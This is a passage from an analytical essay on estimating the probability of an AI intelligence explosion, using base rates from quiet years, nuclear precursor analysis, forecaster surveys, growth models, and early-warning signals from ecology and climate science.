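He combined the three versions, put some weight on impossibility, and arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. The figure fell to 4.6% for someone who was sure in advance that AGI would not arrive by 2025. Much of that drop comes from having 11 years left instead of 16, but the average yearly probability also falls, from about 0.5% to 0.4%.

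In a simplified calculation with f = 1/300 and 70 failures as before, suppose the next ten years contain 50 trials instead of 10 because effort is growing five times faster. The ten-year probability then rises from 2.6% to 12%. Counting trials by effort already includes the growth in computing power in the prior, so treating that growth as a separate warning sign would count it twice.

Critics object that the probability of success on the "first trial" may be meaningless, because research in 1956 was not an attempt that either produced AGI or failed, and nobody could point to the moment when it ended. If so, everything calculated from that probability is worthless too. Davidson accepts that independent trials are unrealistic but replies that the formula doesn't require them, because it also describes a spread of beliefs about how long the project will take. With one virtual success, a first-trial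 probability of 1/300 is equivalent to saying in 1956 that there was an even chance of AGI within 299 years.

That answers the objection to the mathematics and makes the prior easier to argue about. Someone who thinks a sensible person in 1956 would have guessed a median of 50 years should use 1/51, which raises our ten-year prior to 7.7%. Davidson also tried models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. In these, the chance of success is close to zero in the early years, rises, and then slowly falls. When he held the probability of success within 100 years fixed, requiring two achievements raised the calendar-year forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%. The forecasts are this close partly because none of the models takes account of how many achievements are still missing, which might be only one.

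### What near misses add

A count of events leaves out most of what happens in years without one. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misjudged the water level and shut off the emergency cooling. One of them noticed the valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor, which had been running at low power, was not seriously damaged. Eighteen months later much the same sequence went on for hours at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and melted about half of the core. A count of meltdowns at American power plants gives 1977 a zero, the same as a year with no near miss.

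The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program to study precursors, which are events that remove some of the defenses between normal operation and an accident. For each one, analysts look at what failed and estimate the probability that the remaining defenses would have failed as well, leading to core damage. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimate of the accident rate, even if there has never been an accident.

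Suppose a fleet of reactors has run for 500 reactor-years without core damage. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% per reactor-year, and the Jeffreys prior gives an average hazard of 0.1%. Suppose the record also includes one event with a 10% chance of ending in core damage, four with a 1% chance and ten with a 0.1% chance. These add up to 0.15 expected accidents, or 0.03% per reactor-year. A second fleet has the same record except for two more events at 10%, so its total is 0.35, or 0.07% per reactor-year. Both fleets have had zero accidents, so every estimator that uses only the accident count and the operating time would give them the same rate.

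The method works because an accident that passes through a precursor has a chance of stopping there, and the near misses show how often only chance prevented an accident. Its weakness is that it depends on the conditional probabilities. Engineers can calculate these for reactors because they have tested valves, pumps and generators thousands of times, but the total leaves out any sequence that nobody included in the model. In the first fleet, one event accounts for two-thirds of the estimated accident rate, which would fall by 60% if that event's true probability was 1% instead of 10%. A regulator who looks harder will also find more precursors, even if the plants are no more dangerous than before.

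The roughly doubled pace of development that METR reported at Anthropic may be a precursor to an intelligence explosion. The worried forecaster put the chance of an explosion after a doubling at 12.5%, and we saw that 1% might be equally defensible. Neither figure can be calculated from tested components. For someone who accepts that the doubling is a precursor, the relevant number is the whole 12.5%, or the whole 1%, because the doubling may still be developing. Dividing 12.5% by 70 years would give a hazard of 0.18% a year, but this division makes sense only for precursors that are over, such as the leak at Davis-Besse, which the operators closed off.

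Davidson thinks his method is less useful when an event has clear precursors that we could identify in advance. For example, we would see signs of a large civilization on Mars long before it was finished. He suggests that the quiet-year calculation may still help to predict when the first clear signs of such an event will appear. For AI, we could apply it to a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Once an auditor had confirmed a doubling, we could switch to reasoning about what happens after one.

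### When the hazard is not constant

All these estimators assume stationarity, meaning that the hazard is the same in every trial. They also treat the trials as exchangeable, so the order of outcomes makes no difference. These assumptions are often a fair approximation for earthquakes over a few decades, but they produce a strange result for a technology under rapid development.

Under the time-invariant Laplace rule, the estimated hazard falls with each year in which nothing happens. In 2016, after 60 quiet years, it was 1/60, or 1.7% a year, and in 2026 it is 1/70, or 1.4%. The estimate from Davidson's rule also falls, though only from 1/360 to 1/370. Over the same decade AI systems went from narrow tools to programs that write much of the code at leading companies. A reader objected in a comment below his post on Laplace's rule that technology presumably makes success more likely over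 time, and neither rule allows for that.

Davidson's framework leaves out any evidence of how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are approaching it, and he lists this among its weaknesses. In 2021 he thought the omission made his forecasts for the next few years too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Five years later, it could make the framework's near-term forecasts too low.

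To see how much depends on a constant hazard, suppose that it has been growing steadily since 1956. Most of the 70 quiet years then carry little information about the present, because the hazard was tiny when they passed. We can express the whole record as an equivalent number of years at today's hazard and apply the time-invariant Laplace rule to that, adding up the next ten years in the same way:

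| Hazard | 70 quiet years are worth | Upper bound on today's hazard rate (rule of three) | Event within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70 years | 4.3% a year | 12.5% |
| Doubles every 20 years | 26 years | 11% a year | 31% |
| Doubles every 10 years | 14 years | 21% a year | 50% |
| Doubles every 5 years | 7 years | 42% a year | 75% |

The table shows how little 70 quiet years can prove. Each row fits those years if the hazard started low enough, so we can't use the record to choose between rows. We have to choose using knowledge about the technology, which these methods were meant to do without. The bottom row is not a forecast, because it includes the virtual event that makes Laplace's rule aggressive and because the doubling times are invented.

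Measuring trials in computation partly accounts for a rising hazard, because more trials fit into each year as computing grows. But each failed trial still lowers the estimated chance of the next one, and a 1% increase in computing power counts the same whether the systems it produces are very bad at research or nearly able to do it alone. If progress depends mainly on better data or algorithms, a forecaster who counts computation could also be as badly wrong as one who counts years.

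An analyst can still use the quiet years by ending the count before the indicators begin to move. The analyst could start with the 2.6% prior based on calendar years, or a similar one from a count that ends in 2020, and treat everything measured since then as evidence with its own likelihood ratio. Faster progress can then raise the probability, and another calendar year doesn't automatically lower it. The analyst still has to estimate how probable the recent progress would have been without an approaching explosion, which may be harder than counting years.

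### Records that only survivors can read

An event that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it, so every observer will find a past without one, even if the hazard was high. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this survivorship bias. Some would give the years without the event almost no weight, while others would count them as usual, arguing that a low hazard also makes it more likely that observers exist at all. The problem is serious for human extinction but mild for an intelligence explosion, which people could survive and would probably notice.

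A related bias comes from choosing where the record begins. Sevilla and Erdil list pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population, starting with the Antonine Plague of the second century. A record that begins with that plague because it is first on the list is bound to contain at least one event, so they leave the first event out of the count. For extinction, extrapolating from events that leave observers alive is safer, as astronomers do with small asteroid impacts.

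## Taking a base rate from forecasters and growth models

A count of quiet years leaves out what researchers have learned about how close AI is to doing its own research. Forecasts can include that knowledge, and so can growth models, which calculate how fast progress would be if AI supplied the research labor. Either can provide a prior, but that prior already includes evidence up to some date. A forecaster who has read METR's November report will give a probability that reflects it, so multiplying that probability by the report's likelihood ratio would count the report twice. The surveys described here all closed before November, so an analyst could use them as a prior for METR's report, but not for evidence the respondents had already seen.

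### What forecasters have answered

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential risk. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that it included 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, and 89 experts. They made forecasts and wrote arguments meant to improve one another's forecasts. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the organizers had expected the two groups to converge, but they didn't.

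By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports, which gives no reason to prefer either median. The AI questions went differently. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to the scores language models actually reached on three benchmarks:

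| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. Their product is 17, but the same improvement in language models probably caused all three results, so 2 or 3 is safer. Both groups expected less progress than there was. Neither finding is much evidence about extinction, which depends on what happens after that progress.

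The institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month. The panel includes experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition, under which a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if that happened, expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters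 also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by the end of 2039. The figure is approximate because the two medians may come from different forecasters. A 20% chance spread evenly over the period is a hazard of about 1.6% a year, or 15% over ten years. Forecasters who can look at current AI systems therefore give a higher probability than any of the quiet-year estimates, which ran from 2.6% to 12.5%. However, their forecast is for AGI, not an intelligence explosion.

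The institute came closer to asking about an explosion in late 2025, when it designed a survey around the idea that AI would speed up AI research. The main results, in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, cover benchmarks, hiring, company valuations and data centers, but include no probability for an explosion. The median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but an OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and luck could explain some of the gap.

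An analyst can correct for this by raising the panel's forecasts of benchmarks, but has to argue separately for raising its other forecasts about AI. Wiblin (2026) points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that companies can check automatically whether code works, which makes it unusually easy to train AI to code, and that coding is only one part of AI research. So forecasters who underestimate coding scores may not underestimate how soon AI can choose good research questions.

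### How wording changes the answer

Some of the panel's most useful forecasts are conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, closed in June 2026, that asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. To get a single number, a reader has to weight the two by the probability of rapid progress.

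The panel's 2025 answers don't directly give that probability. The institute asked what percentage of the panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the scenario most like the world, but its report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of that scenario. The pseudonymous writer titotal pointed out the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a respondent thinks rapid progress has a 23% probability, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. That respondent should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

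The reverse case is more worrying. On the same assumptions, a respondent who answered 23% would give rapid progress a probability of only about 4%. If we treat everything short of rapid progress as slow, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is then 2.3%, compared with 3.8% if the respondent really believes 23%. We can't tell which question people thought they were answering, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The institute corrected its report. It had a good reason to ask indirectly, because in 2030 it can count the panelists' choices, whereas people may still be arguing about whether progress was rapid.

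Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the "slow" one has household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Respondents may treat the slowest option as a sensible minimum and move their estimates towards it. Wording had an even larger effect in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people by 2047 when asked about tasks, and by 2116 when asked about occupations.

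The March 2026 study closest to the running example also has a wording problem. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One definition in the study describes an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities", until the process no longer needs people. But the interview script refers to "explosive growth" beyond our comprehension. Ord treats exponential growth as the ordinary pace that human researchers can sustain, so on that point the two definitions describe very different events, and a researcher could consistently accept one and reject the other.

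### Who answers

Field and colleagues report that 20 of their 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and that only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 interviews contained doubts about explosive growth, usually for technical reasons such as a shortage of computing power. Field and colleagues did not ask for probabilities.

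Twenty of the 25 participants shared the concern, but this doesn't show that 80% of AI researchers do. The team invited 182 people, and 157 did not take part. If none of them shared the concern, the proportion among everyone invited would be 11%, and if all of them did, it would be 97%. The invitations were also selective. Seven participants came from a literature search for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", eight from conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. Field and colleagues deliberately looked for dissenters, which was sensible for collecting arguments but makes the proportions even harder to interpret.

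The participants from leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some company participants thought they had better evidence because they had watched progress from inside. Skeptics answered that believers choose to join these companies, and that the companies have an incentive to impress investors. Academics described a culture in which talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a career. Several participants said their colleagues thought much as they did. Seven interviews with people at a handful of companies may therefore contain only two or three independent opinions, and the same could be true of the nine interviews with academics.

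### Combining the answers

Suppose five forecasters put the probability of an explosion at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. An analyst could combine these by taking the mean or median of the probabilities, or the geometric mean of the odds. For the geometric mean, the analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 19 then sounds. The analyst can update the combined prior, or ask all five forecasters to update, then combine their new answers.

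| Rule | Combined prior | Combine, then update | Update, then combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.5% | 69% | 40% |
| Median | 2% | 28% | 28% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 31% | 31% |

With the mean, averaging the five forecasts before updating on the alarm gives 69%, while updating each forecast first and then averaging gives 40%. The results differ because the alarm is also evidence about the forecasters. A forecaster who put the probability of an explosion at 40% thought an alarm about eight times as probable as one who put it at 0.1%, so the 40% forecast should get more weight once the alarm sounds. A simple average of the updated forecasts leaves this out. If the analyst regards the forecasts as five rival estimates, one of which is right, 69% is the correct figure.

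The geometric mean of the odds avoids the problem, because multiplying all five odds by 19 also multiplies their geometric mean by 19. Many forecasters use it as a default for combining the views of equally well-informed people. But as with reference classes, a single forecast of 0% makes it zero. The median is hard for any one person to shift, so it poorly reflects the views of a worried minority. If the highest forecast in the example rose from 40% to 90%, the mean would nearly double to 20.5%, while the median would stay at 2%.

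Published surveys mostly report medians. The tournament's 3% and 0.38%, for example, are the median answers of each group. To calculate an expected loss, an analyst would need the full distribution of answers.

### From a growth equation to a probability

Growth models replace the question "how likely is an explosion?" with questions about how research works. The usual starting point, as Ord describes it, is the equation

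rate of progress = k × Aʳ

where A is the capability of AI systems and k is a constant. Suppose A doubles. The rate of progress is then 2ʳ times as high, while the next doubling has to cover twice as much ground, so it takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the last one. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, doublings get slower. If r is above 1, each takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and the curve reaches a vertical asymptote.

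The value of r depends on two opposing effects, which the economist Charles Jones built into his theory of growth. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work, and λ measures how much of the benefit remains. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and β measures how quickly. In the version Ord sets out, A is the efficiency of AI software, so with a fixed stock of computers, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. This gives r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is then explosive only if λ is larger than β, so that the extra researchers outweigh the increasing difficulty of the research.

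The loop is weaker while people still do part of the work. If doubling the AI researchers raises research effort by only a fraction s as much as doubling all researchers would, then r = 1 + sλ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r would be 1.2 under full automation but only 0.9 if s were one half. Chan and colleagues judged that automation had not yet triggered an explosion, which could mean either that the loop is weak or that it is strong but still incomplete. Their condition of self-sustaining acceleration, taken from Cunningham and colleagues, corresponds in this equation to r above 1 with every outside input held fixed.

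To see what r means for a warning, take the one drafted earlier, of three years' progress within twelve months. Suppose that A normally doubles every six months, so that three years' progress is six doublings, and that after a doubling of the pace the first of them takes three months:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Six doublings take | Vertical asymptote after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 26 months | never |
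| 1.0 | the same | 18 months | never |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 13 months | 23 months |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 9 months | 10 months |
| 2.0 | 50% shorter | 6 months | 6 months |

From this starting point, the warning comes true only if r is at least about 1.26, so an r above 1 is not enough. It is not always necessary either, since a constant tenfold speed-up would produce ten years' progress every year with r at exactly 1. Ord likewise notes that the danger does not depend on the shape of the curve.

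Nobody knows r, but an analyst can assign probabilities to its possible values, then run the model thousands of times, drawing a value at random each time. The share of runs in which the event happens is the probability. Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden used such simulations for the Forethought estimates quoted earlier, such as about 60% for at least three years' progress in a year or less. Those simulations begin when AI can already do the research by itself. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of reaching that point in time would have a prior of 12% (20% of 60%).

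With r as the only unknown, the calculation needs no simulation. The next table assumes a bell-shaped spread of belief with a standard deviation of 0.4:

| Best guess for r | Probability that r is above 1 | Probability of three years in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 26% |
| 1.2 | 69% | 44% |

The worried forecaster's 12.5% for an explosion after a doubling matches a best guess of about 0.8, and the alternative of 1% matches about 0.33. The two sides can now argue about duplicated work and the difficulty of finding ideas, on which there is some evidence. But they would need a lot of it, because raising the best guess by 0.4, from 0.8 to 1.2, more than triples the probability. Ord warns that near the border between kinds of growth, the outcome is extremely sensitive to small differences, while measurements of AI capability are rough and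 noisy.

### How long each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain in A immediately sped up research. In practice, an AI system has to finish designing, training or testing something before its successor can benefit. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, and shows that a vertical asymptote is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If rounds have a minimum length, only a finite number fit before any date, and each adds only a finite amount. Even shrinking towards zero may not be enough, because if the rounds take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, and there is no asymptote however much each round adds.

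He illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one because the digital researchers now run twice as fast, the next takes half a year, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take 46.5 months in total, but each later one takes a month. After four years computers are then 64 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast. They still get about 4,000 times faster every year after that, so the limit is little reassurance.

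Generation time makes the prior for a true asymptote close to zero, but it may barely change the prior for three years' progress in twelve months. In the row of the earlier table with r at 1.5, if each round doubles A, a minimum of one month per round lengthens the six doublings only from 9 months to just under 10. With a minimum of two months, they take at least 13 months (three for the first and two for each of the others), so the warning fails whatever the value of r.

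Real generation times range from seconds for changes to the software around an existing model, to months for a new model's main training run, to decades for a new way of making chips. Ord thinks the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements unless the slower ones also made progress. He suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their main training stages take. The probability is as sensitive to this duration as it is to r, and a company can simply time it.

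### What a simulation leaves out

A simulation varies an equation's inputs but not the equation itself, so the spread of its results doesn't account for the equation being wrong. In Ord's example, each AI researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, so progress follows A × log A instead of a power of A. Growth is then faster than exponential but never reaches an asymptote, and no choice of r reproduces it. A few years of data might fit either equation.

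The model also describes something different from what people fear. A measures efficiency, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion. The model could understate what would happen, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, or overstate it, since even an unlimited number of AI researchers might do badly at tasks where nobody has a clear way to score the output.

Suppose the model gives a 12% probability of an explosion, and an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that its equation is badly wrong. The model then contributes 70% of 12%, or about 8 percentage points. The other 30% could add between 0 and 30 points, depending on how likely an explosion is if the equation is wrong. The prior therefore lies between about 8% and 38%, and the analyst has to choose a point in that range by judgement, as the forecasters did.

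### Whether agreement between the two counts as evidence

Suppose a panel and a growth model both give 12%, and the analyst would otherwise have used the 2.6% from the quiet years. Moving from 2.6% to 12% multiplies the odds by about 5. If the two estimates are based on entirely separate evidence, the analyst should multiply the odds by about 5 twice, which gives 41%. If they are based on the same evidence, the answer stays at 12%.

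These sources overlap a good deal. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Model, which predicts when AI will take over coding at the leading companies, originally depended on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts the same measurements. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, one researcher at a leading company used METR's trend for planning and called 40-hour tasks an important milestone. The interviewers also asked participants about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself within a single year, and described it to anyone who hadn't read it. Shortly afterwards, they asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion.

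If METR's tasks are a poor guide to research ability, the panel and the models will be wrong in the same direction. Wiblin lists reasons the tasks could be a poor guide. They are well specified, the human professionals who set the comparison times are new to the code, and the headline figure requires only a 50% success rate. By METR's rule of thumb, when an AI succeeds half the time at tasks of a given length, it fails at about a third of them on every attempt.

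Modelers also rely partly on judgement to choose the spread for inputs such as r, often after reading the same papers and talking to the same people as the forecasters. To make the two sources more independent, an analyst could ask forecasters for their probability before showing them any model, and ask a different group for λ, β and the shortest possible generation time without mentioning explosions. Without such precautions, an analyst who sees both sources at 12% should stay near 12%.

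## Estimating hit and false-alarm rates with no case to learn from

The examples so far have all used the drug test's likelihood ratio of 19, which a laboratory can measure by testing known drug users. No intelligence explosion has ever happened, so the hit rate of an alarm for one is a guess. This matters as much as the missing base rate, because the posterior odds are proportional to both the prior odds and the hit rate. Overestimating either one tenfold makes the posterior odds ten times too high.

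Suppose that an alarm sounds in 5% of quiet periods and that the prior is 5%. The result then depends on the hit rate:

| Hit rate | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Probability after an alarm | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 10 | 34% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 4 | 17% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 1 | 5% | 5% |

Counting false alarms limits how much an alarm can add to the evidence for an event, since the ratio here can't exceed 20. It doesn't usefully limit how much silence can reassure us, because a monitoring system that has never raised a false alarm may be excellent or may be unable to raise an alarm at all.

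Analysts have tried to make up for the lack of past cases by borrowing a hit rate from similar events, simulating the event, and asking forecasters what they would expect to see. Ecologists and climate scientists have the longest experience with borrowing and simulating, because they want to predict collapses that may happen only once in a particular lake or ocean current.

### Collapses that look forewarned

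A lake can absorb fertilizer for years and then turn quickly from clear to green. A tipping point is the threshold at which such a system shifts to a different state. Ecologists often picture the system as a ball in a bowl. Random knocks push the ball around, and the sides of the bowl return it to the bottom. As the system deteriorates, the bowl gets shallower, so the ball rolls further from the bottom and takes longer to return.

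This should raise both the variance and the autocorrelation of the data before a collapse. In the simplest model, a pull of strength k draws the system back to its normal state while random disturbances of size σ act on it. The variance settles at σ²/2k, and the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between readings taken a time t apart, is e^(−kt). If the pull halves, the variance doubles, and an autocorrelation of 0.37 rises to 0.61. Researchers can measure both without knowing anything about lakes, so they hoped to use them as general warning signals.

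Researchers tested the signals on records of past collapses, such as the ends of ice ages, and often found rising variance or autocorrelation beforehand. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed why this test can mislead in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They took the name from *People v. Collins*, a 1968 California Supreme Court case. A mathematics instructor had testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. The lower courts treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. But several people in a city of millions might match, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

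The same confusion can arise with collapses because some happen by pure chance. A stable population may have enough bad luck in a row to fall below the level at which it can recover. This is unlikely for any one population, but a researcher who searches the historical record for collapses will find the populations it happened to.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if its numbers fall below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so nothing was pushing it towards a tipping point and any warning of one would be a false alarm. Over 50,000 units of time, 266 of 1,000 simulated populations collapsed anyway. (They also mention 20,000 runs in the preprint without explaining how the two totals relate.) They then used Kendall's τ to measure whether variance and autocorrelation were rising before each collapse. Kendall's τ is 1 if every later value is higher than every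 earlier one and about 0 if there is no trend. Many of the collapsed populations had a much stronger upward trend than those that survived.

A run of chance losses produced the trend. A stable population keeps returning toward its average, so it can cross the threshold only through a rapid series of losses. The readings during that series are unusually far from the average and unusually close to one another, which raises both statistics.

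Boettiger and Hastings argue that these cases should not count as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still more likely to recover than to collapse when the forecast was made. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they added that any unusually large fluctuation tends to show rising variance, whether or not a collapse follows. An alarm based on variance would therefore also sound for fluctuations that did not end in collapse, and a collection of collapses leaves those out.

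Suppose every collapse in an archive happened by chance, and variance rose before 70% of the collapses but during only 20% of ordinary periods. A researcher would calculate a hit rate of 70% and a likelihood ratio of 3.5. But if the signal was designed to detect collapses caused by deterioration, the researcher would know nothing about its hit rate for those, because the archive would contain no deteriorating systems.

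Experiments avoid this problem because a researcher can push some tanks of water fleas towards collapse, leave others alone, and keep the results from every tank. Historical transitions have no such control group. If the transition to industry began with a lucky run of inventions, a burst of inventions will look like a warning sign of economic transitions, and anyone who applies that sign to AI will give it too much weight. Hanson's class of growth transitions has only two members, so one such accident would be half the evidence.

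### Hit rates from simulated collapses

Researchers can simulate as many collapses as they want and know the cause of each. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, used simulations to estimate hit and false-alarm rates from a single record. They fitted two models to the record, one of a stable system and one of a system that steadily loses stability until its normal state disappears. They then ran each fitted model 500 times and applied the warning signal to every run. The deteriorating model's runs gave the hit rate, and the stable model's runs gave the false-alarm rate.

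They also varied the criterion and plotted the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each setting to produce a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A useless signal gives a straight diagonal line, because it is as likely to raise an alarm when no collapse is coming as when one is.

They compared rising variance with a likelihood method, which measures how much more probable the whole record is under the deteriorating model than under the stable one. Their three records were a simulated population with 40 readings, a laboratory population of water fleas with 16, and an Antarctic ice core with 121 readings from before an ancient glaciation.

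| Record | Collapses caught by variance, at 5% false alarms | Collapses caught by the likelihood method, at 5% false alarms | False alarms from variance, when catching 90% | False alarms from the likelihood method, when catching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, an alarm based on variance has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the odds of a transition. Boettiger and Hastings had chosen that tank of water fleas as an example in which variance rose before the crash, but rising variance was also common in the stable simulations. In one of them, autocorrelation rose by chance with a τ of 0.7.

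The likelihood method does far better on the two real records. On the simulated population, though, it raises slightly more false alarms than variance when both must catch 90% of collapses. Which signal is better can depend on the criterion, and so on how harmful a missed collapse is compared with a false alarm.

The perfect score for the ice core needs the most cautious reading, because it means only that the method could tell 500 runs of one set of equations from 500 runs of another. One glaciation isn't enough to establish whether the climate followed either set of equations beforehand. Boettiger and Hastings call their analysis a "best-case scenario" because it assumes that the system is approaching the kind of tipping point the signals were designed for. A sudden shock, a chance fluctuation or a very rapid deterioration could cause a collapse without the expected trend.

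Later work suggests that the best case is uncommon. *Early warning signals* (2013) notes that the warning behavior may occur only in certain types of ecological system. According to the review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), most studies of ecosystem tipping points still rely on models, and a large analysis of empirical data rarely detected threshold responses. Machine learning can find tipping points in artificial data, but *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) reports that researchers have rarely shown this on real data.

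Researchers often summarize an ROC curve by the area beneath it, which is 1 for a perfect detector. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) warns that this number can mislead when transitions are rare. Most alarms may then be false, as in the drug test, even if the area is close to 1. The paper recommends a check from research on epileptic seizures, which is to run the detector on surrogate data that lack the pattern it is supposed to find. If it scores nearly as well on those data, its score on the real data is little evidence that it detects the pattern.

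Like the ice-core result, Li and colleagues' test for accelerating AI progress takes its error rates from an assumed model. It therefore can't provide a hit rate for an explosion that doesn't follow that model.

### Putting a date on a collapse

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Climate scientists worry that it could collapse, and a few have tried to estimate when. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, looked for signs that it was losing stability in a long record of sea temperatures and extrapolated them to a collapse around the middle of this century. They used temperatures because continuous direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004.

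Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) rejected such dates in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. They questioned the assumptions behind the extrapolation, the use of one temperature record to represent the whole circulation, and the treatment of gaps in the older observations, but they did not argue that the circulation is safe.

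Uncertainty about the rate of decline makes an extrapolated date of collapse very uncertain. In Boettiger and Hastings' deteriorating model, a stability parameter starts at r₀ and falls by m each year, so the collapse comes after r₀/m years. Suppose the best estimate is that the circulation loses 1% of its starting stability each year, with a standard error of half a percentage point. The best guess for the collapse is then 100 years after the start. But the 95% interval for the yearly loss runs from 0.02% to 1.98%, so the interval for the date runs from about 50 to 5,000 years after the start. If the standard error were slightly larger, the interval for the yearly loss would include zero, and the interval for the date would have no upper limit. This assumes that the model is right and that the decline continues at a constant rate.

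*Predicting tipping points* (2026) raises another problem with the simulations. When the circulation collapses in a climate model, it isn't clear whether this is a true shift between two stable states or a temporary response that could reverse. Before using such a run to measure a hit rate, a researcher has to decide whether a warning that preceded the collapse counts as a hit.

Researchers still disagree about the evidence. The titles of *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) seem to contradict each other. Both papers could be right, because in the standard model the average state changes little before the tipping point, so the circulation could lose stability without having weakened much. In that case, its strength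 so far offers little reassurance. There has also been no modern collapse to test the warning signals against. A predicted date in the 2050s can eventually be checked, but too late to help much in deciding whether to act.

### Error rates that depend on how rare the target is

Even if someone measured analysts' hit rate, perhaps by giving them realistic exercises in which half the cases were real, that rate might not hold when the real event was rare.

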